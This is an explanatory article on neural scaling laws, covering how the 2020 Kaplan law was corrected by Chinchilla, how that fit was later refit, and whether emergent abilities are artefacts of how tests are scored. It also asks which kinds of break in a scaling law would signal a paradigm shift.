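# Breaks in AI scaling laws as evidence of a paradigm shift

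## Loss, test scores and what counts as a break

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula, fitted to experimental results, that relates a neural network's performance to the resources used to train it. The best-known scaling laws are for large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and relate performance to computing power, the amount of training text and the size of the network. Researchers at OpenAI published an influential set of these laws in 2020. Developers use scaling laws to plan large training runs from the results of small ones.

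Results do not always follow the formulas. Other researchers corrected the 2020 law in 2022. Some abilities appeared abruptly as models grew, press reports in 2024 claimed that larger models were no longer worth their cost, and several measures of capability have since risen faster than before. Any of these breaks might be a sign of a paradigm shift, meaning a change in how frontier systems are built or learn that is so large that findings about earlier systems no longer apply. Whether a particular break is such a sign depends a good deal on what people measured and what they compared it with.

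### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper just mentioned, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The network receives a huge body of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the network, random at the start) so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token comes next. Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The sample efficiency black hole* that frontier models go through tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A person hears and reads perhaps 200 million by adulthood.

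Pretraining produces a base model. Developers then train it further for conversation or reasoning, and wrap it in software (a "harness") that lets it use tools.

Loss is the measure of how badly a model predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One looks up the probability that the model gave to each token before it came, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages. Suppose that every word is one token and that a model gave these probabilities:

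| Token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The logarithms add up to 10.13, and a quarter of that is 2.53, the loss on this sentence. Lower is better, and a model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 would score 2.36. Researchers also call this average the cross-entropy loss or the log-perplexity. Its exponential, here about 12.6, is the perplexity, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 12.6 equally likely tokens. In practice, researchers compute the average over millions of tokens of held-out text, which is kept out of the training data so that a model cannot score well by having memorised it.

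No model could reduce the loss on real text to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The next word after "I really like", for example, could be "chocolate" or "cheese". This unpredictability sets a floor on the loss, and the part of the loss above that floor is called the reducible loss.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes six operations per parameter per token, two to produce the prediction and about four to work out how the parameters should change. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about eight million times as much, to stay on the trend of earlier GPT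 models.

Most people care about downstream scores, which are results on tasks such as arithmetic, coding or exam questions, rather than loss itself. Much of the dispute is about how loss relates to these scores.

### Why shrinking gains are not a break

The central finding, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, summarises it, is that training loss falls predictably as model size, data and compute grow, and that it does so along a power law. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For loss L and compute C the simplest form is

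L = A · C^(−α)

where A and α are positive constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log A − α log C, which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. Logarithmic axes, on which each equal step stands for an equal multiplication, therefore turn a power law into a straight line.

The slope is very shallow. Kaplan and colleagues estimated α for compute at about 0.050, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Toby Ord reads the same number off their graph, where lowering the loss from 6 to 3 takes a millionfold increase in compute. He adds that a casual reader can easily miss this, because the axes are scaled so that the line runs from one corner to the other whatever its slope.

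The table below compares two invented scaling laws that both start at a loss of 3.00. The first has an exponent of 0.05 and no floor. The second has a floor of 1.5 and an exponent of 0.1 for the loss above that floor.

| Compute (first run = 1) | Loss, no floor | Fall in loss per added unit of compute, no floor | Loss, floor at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | – | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.036 | 2.69 |
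| 100 | 2.38 | 0.0032 | 2.45 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.00029 | 2.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.89 | 0.000026 | 2.10 |

The law without a floor holds exactly throughout the table, yet with each tenfold increase in compute, the improvement per unit of compute falls to roughly a tenth of what it was. Such diminishing returns are part of a power law, so a report that the latest model cost ten times as much as the last one and improved by less is not, on its own, evidence that a scaling law has failed.

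*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form of a scaling law with a floor as L = L∞ + A · C^(−α), where L∞ is the floor. The straight line appears only after one subtracts L∞ from the loss. Without the subtraction, the curve flattens as it nears the floor, and someone who had fitted a pure power law to the early points would mistake the flattening for a break. In the table, the two laws differ by 0.02 after the first tenfold increase, which noise could easily hide, and by 0.21 at the end. The forum post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* notes that published scaling laws can also fit similar data and still extrapolate very differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the floor but noted that their curves would have to flatten before they reached zero. Most later work includes it, and *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language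 Models* (2024) gives its usual interpretation as the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of natural text. Nobody knows its value for the data that frontier companies use.

A disappointing gain therefore counts as a break only if results depart from the fitted curve by more than the uncertainty of the fit. Even then, the break may be fairly ordinary. Manufacturing costs also tend to follow power laws, falling by a constant proportion with every doubling of cumulative production. Construction Physics' *How Accurate Are Learning Curves?* discusses a study of 87 such curves, most of them for chemicals and energy technologies. The slope often changed, and the rate in the first half of the data was a poor predictor of the rate in the second. Scaling laws for loss may well be more reliable than cost curves, but one that has held so far could still break, and a break would not necessarily mean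 that the technology had turned into a different one.

### Where a break can occur

People who speak of scaling "breaking" may have any of three relationships in mind.

The narrowest kind of break is in loss against compute, the relationship that the scaling laws proper describe. It occurs when a training run ends with a loss clearly above or below the value the formula gives for its compute. Better data or a better network design could push the loss below the line, and a poor original fit could leave it on either side.

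Downstream scores vary less smoothly with loss or compute. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites three-digit addition, which language models could hardly do until they reached a certain size, when their scores jumped. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolation from the smaller ones did not predict it, though they disagree about how much of this definition the known examples meet. Scores can also change when loss does not. Models do drastically better on hard problems when they write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before answering, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, points out in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that their perplexity does not fall. A scaling law for loss can therefore hold perfectly without reflecting this kind of change.

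Most public argument is about capability plotted against calendar time, the measure furthest removed from the scaling laws, which contain no dates. One example plots models' time horizons by release date. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Such a trend depends on how fast companies add compute as well as on how much that compute improves the models. Under the 2020 exponent, a company that multiplies its training compute by four every year lowers its loss by about 7 per cent a year, and one that multiplies it by ten lowers it by 11 per cent. Switching from fourfold to tenfold growth would look like an acceleration over time, even though the scaling law had not changed. Conversely, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that Transformer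 reports, so a slow year for pretraining gains could reflect a small training run rather than a break in the law.

### What "paradigm shift" can mean

"Paradigm shift" is used just as loosely. It often means a new training recipe. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* call spending more compute on each answer, after training is over, "a recent paradigm shift". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has a similar kind of change in mind when he divides the field's history into an "age of research" up to 2020, an "age of scaling" up to 2025, and a return to research since. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him alongside researchers who have left frontier companies to try other architectures and training methods. A change of recipe is comparatively easy to establish because it is a deliberate decision.

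A new kind of internal algorithm is harder to see. A network might answer addition problems from memorised examples, and later in the same training run use a general procedure that carries digits. Its internal computation would have changed even though the training recipe had not. A jump in a test score is a reason to look for such a change, but does not prove one, because a mechanism that improves gradually can also push a score over a threshold.

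The third is a new rate of progress, where the same sort of system improves faster. None of the three implies the others. For example, more chips can speed up progress with the old recipe, and a new recipe may only keep an old trend going.

These distinctions matter to people who work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. They cannot experiment on future systems, so they test their methods on current language models and hope that the findings carry over. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explicitly assumes that developers will keep working within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future, and that capability will not take large, discontinuous jumps as long as computation and research effort grow continuously. It also allows for progress to accelerate if AI systems automate research. Faster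 progress over time would therefore be consistent with these assumptions, but would leave less time for the work. A new recipe, or an unexplained jump in capability without a jump in inputs, would undermine them. Even continuous progress would not guarantee that current methods keep working. Pachocki expects the main current methods of auditing models for alignment to degrade further as pretraining loss falls, without any change of paradigm.

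### Four questions for each case

Judging a reported break requires knowing what, if anything, was predicted beforehand, what was observed, whether the break still appears under a different measure, and whether its cause is known.

The prediction has to be on record before the result. Researchers can nearly always fit a smooth curve to a jump after seeing it, and CSET observes that the measures that made emergent abilities look gradual came only after those abilities had appeared. People's forecasts are a weaker standard than a fitted formula, but they still show what counted as surprising. In forecasting competitions organised by the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, participants in 2021 badly underestimated models' 2022 test scores, but their forecasts a year later for 2023 were much closer.

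An observation offered as evidence of a break must concern the relationship that supposedly broke. OpenAI's November 2026 chart shows the loss of its base models by date. Raschka welcomed it but said he would still love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that axis, the chart can show that loss fell faster in some years than in others, but not whether any model departed from a law relating loss to compute.

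A change in measurement can create an apparent break. Suppose a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits "chocolate" in the earlier sentence into two tokens, while the model gives the whole word the same probability as before. The logarithms still add up to 10.13, but the average now runs over five tokens and falls from 2.53 to 2.03, although the prediction is no better. Under the 2020 exponent, a real fall of that size would have taken almost ninety times the compute. Changing the test text can mislead in a similar way, because code and prose are not equally predictable. The fitted law also depends on method. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) found that the choice of equation, training set-up and optimisation method can each alter the law and the conclusions researchers draw from it. For downstream scores, the usual check is to replace all-or-nothing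 marking with partial credit. If the jump then disappears, the underlying skill probably grew gradually. But CSET stresses that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice, since a program that almost works, for example, is not much use.

The cause of a break determines which kind of paradigm shift, if any, the break is evidence for. An unexpectedly low loss might come from cleaner data, a new architecture, a larger training run than outsiders had assumed, or test material that leaked into the training set. Only the new architecture would be a new recipe in any strong sense, and the leak would not be progress. Frontier companies seldom publish enough about their runs for outsiders to tell these explanations apart.

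## The 2020 scaling law for loss and its correction in 2022

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the scaling law Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 was wrong about how to divide training compute between model size and data. They also found that the largest language models of the time had far too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on.

### The 2020 law and its advice

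Kaplan and colleagues mainly trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When only the number of parameters N limited a model, its loss fell in proportion to N^(−0.076), so doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. When only the number of tokens D was limiting, the loss fell in proportion to D^(−0.095). The shape of the network hardly mattered, as changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by a few per cent. LSTMs, an older type of network, matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but did worse on later ones.

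Training compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for the data, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as many tokens. They also advised stopping training while the loss was still about 10 per cent above the value it would eventually reach.

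Developers followed the advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their laws could not hold indefinitely. Their recipe increased the data so slowly that the law for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP and a trillion parameters, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way, and concluded that the laws must fail there or earlier. Gopher's training run, at about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, was close to that point. They had therefore predicted a breakdown, but the 2022 correction had other causes.

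### Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to estimate the best split between parameters and data, using three methods. The models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

One method was to train each model size for four different lengths of time, then find which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and train models of many sizes on each. At a given budget, loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, because a very small model cannot make full use of the text and a very large one is trained on too little of it. The lowest point on the curve gives the best model size for that budget.

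The remaining method was to fit a formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest possible loss, set by the unpredictability of the text. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by having a finite amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimising the loss gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

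| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed compute budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The new advice was to grow both about equally, so that ten times the compute buys a model about 3.2 times larger and 3.2 times as much text. For Gopher's budget, this meant a model roughly a quarter of Gopher's size trained on over four times as many tokens. DeepMind trained such a model and called it Chinchilla. Putting both models into the formula gives the following losses:

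| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Shrinking the model raises the loss by 0.03, and the extra text lowers it by 0.09. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that the net reduction of 0.06 is equivalent to a large increase in compute. By the same formula, a well-proportioned run (about 16 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens) would have matched Gopher's loss with a quarter of Gopher's compute.

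Chinchilla also scored higher than Gopher on tests. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher scored 60.0. Competitive forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4 per cent by June 2023. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1 per cent and Gopher 54.4. The two models also used different optimisation algorithms and slightly different tokenizers and mixes of data, so model size and amount of data may not account for the whole gain. In a tighter comparison, Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, about the size that the 2020 law recommended, and the other had 2.80 billion, about the size that their own law recommended. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

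Both laws cover only how to get the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. A company with millions of users also pays to run the model, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Gopher at about one training token per parameter, Chinchilla at 20 and Meta's LLaMA-3 8B at about 1,875. Meta's choice does not contradict the Chinchilla law, because Meta was also taking the cost of running the model into account.

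### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the error to the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each training step. Developers usually raise the rate over a short warmup and then lower it gradually. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their main runs, lowering the rate over about 130 billion tokens, and measured losses partway through. A run stopped at 10 billion tokens would have done better with a schedule matched to its length, so their method underestimated how well short runs could do. *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives a similar explanation, that the error came from runs that were far from finished.

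Later experiments count against it. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then changed its set-up one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had obtained before adjusting for batch size, the amount of text processed at each step. The adjustment had lowered it to 0.73.

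| Set-up, with changes added in order | Exponent for parameters, RefinedWeb | Exponent for parameters, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 set-up | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warmup for smaller models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate to each model size, without decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

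The last layer of the network turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understated compute by about 10 per cent for the larger models in the experiment and by about 90 per cent for the smallest. The warmup also distorted the result, because it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size and small models needed extra text to get through it. This made small models appear to need more data than they did, so the need for data seemed to grow too slowly with model size. Matching the decay to each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had thought essential, moved the exponent by only 0.03. The final set-up reached their result without any decay.

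In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and used it to generate loss curves for 20 hypothetical models in the 2020 size range. They counted parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had, leaving out the embeddings (the table of numbers the network looks up for each token). Fitting a power law to these curves gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the published 0.73. Experiments with five tiny real models gave 0.74 with this way of counting and 0.49 with all parameters included. Embeddings make up a large share of a small model and a negligible share of a large one, so under the 2020 definition the relationship at small sizes is a curve, even on logarithmic axes. A straight line can fit a short stretch of that curve very well and still give wrong predictions for larger models.

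The two papers weigh the causes of the error differently, partly because Porian and colleagues were trying to explain an exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song were trying to explain 0.73. But both trace the error to how the small runs were counted and trained, and neither explanation requires large models to behave in a new way.

### The correction is corrected

The Chinchilla formula had errors of its own. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), four researchers at Epoch AI recovered the results of 240 runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart, and fitted the formula again:

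L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The original fit had two flaws. The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. Its fitting program also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, as Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed. The early stop explains why their published range for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken around 600,000 training runs.

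The refit strengthened the main advice. The new parameter exponent is 0.51, and the best ratio at Chinchilla's scale is about 20 tokens per parameter, as the other two methods had implied, rather than the roughly 70 implied by the old constants.

Other conclusions shifted more. With the new constants, the predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the gap shrinks from 0.06 to 0.03. Matching Gopher's loss would have taken half its compute rather than a quarter. Chinchilla's reducible loss falls from 0.25 to 0.16 because the floor is higher, so the published formula overestimated the remaining room for improvement by more than half.

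Even the form of the equation is still unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a hybrid of the 2020 and 2022 laws. On one set of runs, both fit the data almost perfectly, with R² values of 0.995 and 0.998, and have similar errors on the most distant extrapolation. When both are fitted to only a restricted selection of those runs, the Chinchilla formula's error on that extrapolation is about six times the hybrid's. Outsiders often cannot redo such fits, because most of the more than 50 scaling papers that Li and colleagues surveyed left out details needed to reproduce their results.

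### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a large-run forecast that succeeded despite these problems. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI's researchers fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained by the same method, without using any partial results from GPT-4's run. The smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a set of OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. The published chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

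OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's downstream performance on part of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as a power law in compute, which let it extrapolate from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart covers only one group. OpenAI reported that the forecasts for the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

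In a task called hindsight neglect, each question describes a bet, including its odds and outcome, and asks whether taking it was the right decision. The answer should depend on the bet's expected value, but the outcome can mislead a model. Among OpenAI's earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task. GPT-4 got nearly every question right, so extending the earlier trend would have given a badly wrong prediction.

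These forecasts concern the same model. Its loss matched the formula's prediction, but its score on one task moved in the opposite direction to the trend. An accurate loss forecast therefore does not show that forecasts of particular abilities are reliable.

### How a law can bend while the system stays the same

A shortage of data is the simplest cause. In the Chinchilla formula, adding parameters without adding text reduces only the part of the loss caused by limited model size. On the original constants, an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would reach a loss of 1.94, no better than Chinchilla. On the refitted constants it would reach 1.95, slightly better than Chinchilla's 1.97. A company that kept enlarging its models on the same text would see its results flatten and might conclude that scaling had stopped working. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula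 to runs that made less than one full pass through their data, so it doesn't cover what happens when a developer runs out of new text and has to repeat it.

Changing the training setup can also shift the fitted curve, sometimes by more at one scale than at another. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warmup and better tuning lowered the loss a lot in small runs but only marginally in large ones. This makes the curve shallower, so scaling appears to help less even though no model has got worse.

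Some improvements instead help more as training compute grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of the mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. In his invented numbers, it might be equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who tested it only at the smaller scale could easily dismiss it. If a developer adopted it and kept scaling, the loss would fall steadily further below the old line, with no sudden jump at the switch.

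When an algorithm helps more at larger scale, its benefit is hard to separate from the benefit of compute. Davidson imagines a company that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, when its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, a gain of about 3.3 times. If the company trained the new algorithms with only its 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, the old ones might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. The rest of the apparent gain came from the larger scale. Davidson guesses that this distortion is small in practice because companies measure progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time.

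Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed an equation for curves with bends in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022):

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is the loss or another measure of performance, x is compute or another resource, a is the limit that y approaches, and the product has one factor for each bend. Bend i has position dᵢ, change in slope cᵢ and sharpness fᵢ, with smaller values of fᵢ giving a sharper bend. With no bends, the equation reduces to an ordinary power law that levels off at a. Caballero and colleagues fitted the equation to results from many areas of machine learning, including cases where performance got worse before improving.

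The equation's weakness is that each bend adds three constants, which earlier data may not determine. Suppose a curve has one bend, with c₁ = 0.1 and f₁ = 0.25. The bend lowers the reducible loss by about 21 per cent at ten times the bend's compute, but by only about 0.00025 per cent at a tenth of the bend's compute. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing a run's random starting point moves its loss by about 0.02, which would hide so small an effect. The equation can therefore describe a bend well only once there are results on both sides of it. The Chinchilla law may itself be bending. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best model size grew more slowly at the top of their range, and suggested that the best models for very large budgets might be even smaller than the law predicts.

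### A large correction to the same kind of system

The 2022 correction was large enough to count as a serious break, because it cut the recommended model size for Gopher's compute budget by a factor of four. But the system hardly changed, as Gopher and Chinchilla were both 80-layer transformers trained to predict the next token of text from the same collection. The break is evidence that researchers had extrapolated too confidently from small runs, and it gives almost no support to the idea of a paradigm shift.

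Some findings about earlier models nevertheless did not hold for Chinchilla. In 2021, Stephanie Lin and colleagues found that larger models tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, which suggested that better imitation of web text would not make models more truthful. But without examples in the prompt, Chinchilla scored 43.6 per cent to Gopher's 29.5, and Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that better modelling of the training data could substantially improve scores. The two models barely differed, however, in the toxicity of their unprompted text. An ordinary correction to a training recipe can therefore overturn one safety-relevant result without making earlier research obsolete in general.

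Kaplan and colleagues had warned of the opposite case, in which steady improvement in loss hides what look like qualitative changes in ability. They compared the loss curve to economic growth, which looks smooth in aggregate and doesn't show which technologies drive it.

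## The emergent abilities of 2022 and the claim that metrics created them

In 2022, researchers reported dozens of abilities that language models seemed to have acquired abruptly. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier warned that a smooth loss curve might hide changes like these. In 2023, three Stanford researchers argued that the jumps came from how the tests were scored.

### Abilities that appeared above a certain scale

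The usual definition of an emergent ability comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which describes it as an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have. That description alone would include abilities that build up gradually, but the paper also requires scores to stay near the level of random guessing up to some scale and then rise well above it.

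"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" takes its examples of emergent abilities from five families of transformer models: OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, where the prompt includes a few solved examples of the task and the model's parameters do not change.

One test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models did so below 68 billion. In another test, Word in Context, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance, but PaLM beat chance at 540 billion parameters. The table gives the training compute before and after each jump, and includes the MMLU exam questions for comparison.

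| Test | Models | Last model near chance (FLOP) | First model well above chance (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.9 |
| Arithmetic | LaMDA | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5.2 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8.7 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 5.6 × 10²³ | 66 |

Some of these steps are very large. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 44 MMLU subjects that emerged with the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The next smaller version had 7 billion parameters and used about a sixty-sixth of the compute. A score that rose steadily between those two sizes would look the same on the graph as one that jumped, so these 44 subjects, nearly a third of the list, are weak evidence of sudden improvement.

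Many of the other examples came from BIG-bench. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks, and on most of them performance improved smoothly as models grew. On others it stayed near zero and then jumped, which the BIG-bench authors called "breakthrough" behaviour. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) list modified arithmetic, figures of speech and identifying chemical elements among the tasks with strong breakthroughs. They add that the BIG-bench authors had already seen such jumps disappear under measures that gave partial credit. Deciding which curves jump also takes some judgement. Two of Wei's co-authors sorted the BIG-bench tasks by hand and listed the chemical elements task as smoothly increasing.

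The scale at which an ability appears is not fixed either. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance while the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, although it was trained with less compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

The Word in Context test shows how easily people can mistake a flat curve for evidence that a new approach is needed. When GPT-3 failed the test, its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. They proposed training a similarly sized bidirectional model, which uses the text on both sides of a word. PaLM succeeded without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's compute.

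### How an all-or-nothing score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from the assumption that a model's loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as the model grows. For example, it might follow a power law:

ℓ = (c/N)^α

Here ℓ is the loss per token, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants. The model then gives the correct token a probability of p = exp(−ℓ), which also changes smoothly.

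Now suppose that an answer has k tokens and that the test gives credit only if all of them are right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the model's average score is

exact-match score = p^k

The average number of wrong tokens, by contrast, is about k(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of five tokens, the two measures compare as follows:

| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
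|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Raising the accuracy per token from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one mistake per answer and adds 14 percentage points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes one mistake but adds 42 points. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes are not independent, but the formula can produce a curve like the published ones without being exact.

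Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets 30 per cent of tokens right would get all five tokens of an answer right about once in 400 attempts. On a test of 100 such questions, it would have a 78 per cent chance of scoring zero. A graph of several such models shows a flat line at zero, even if each model is much better than the one before. One of the BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues analysed has only 32 questions.

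The formula works surprisingly well on the best-known example. Berti and colleagues give GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition as 1 per cent with about 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion. If the exact-match score is p^k, its negative logarithm is the loss on the whole answer, which is 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22 for the three models. A power law in compute drawn through the two smaller models predicts a score of 79 per cent for the largest, so the apparent leap from 8 to 80 per cent is about what a smooth curve would give. However, rounding in the small scores means the prediction could be anywhere from roughly 70 to 90 per cent, and one successful extrapolation made after the fact is weak evidence.

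The same calculation shows why the general scaling laws would not have led anyone to predict the leap. The exponent for addition is about 0.92, compared with the 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text. Between the two largest models, the loss on addition fell by a factor of 11, whereas under the 2020 law the loss on text would fall by only 12 per cent. Smaller models would not have helped much either. By the same curve, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 would get about two sums in 100,000 right, too few for an ordinary test to detect.

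In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei replied to the metric argument by defending exact match on practical grounds, as CSET does. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that all-or-nothing scores can be useful. Wei's argument is a good reason to keep reporting them, but it is not evidence that anything sudden happened inside the model.

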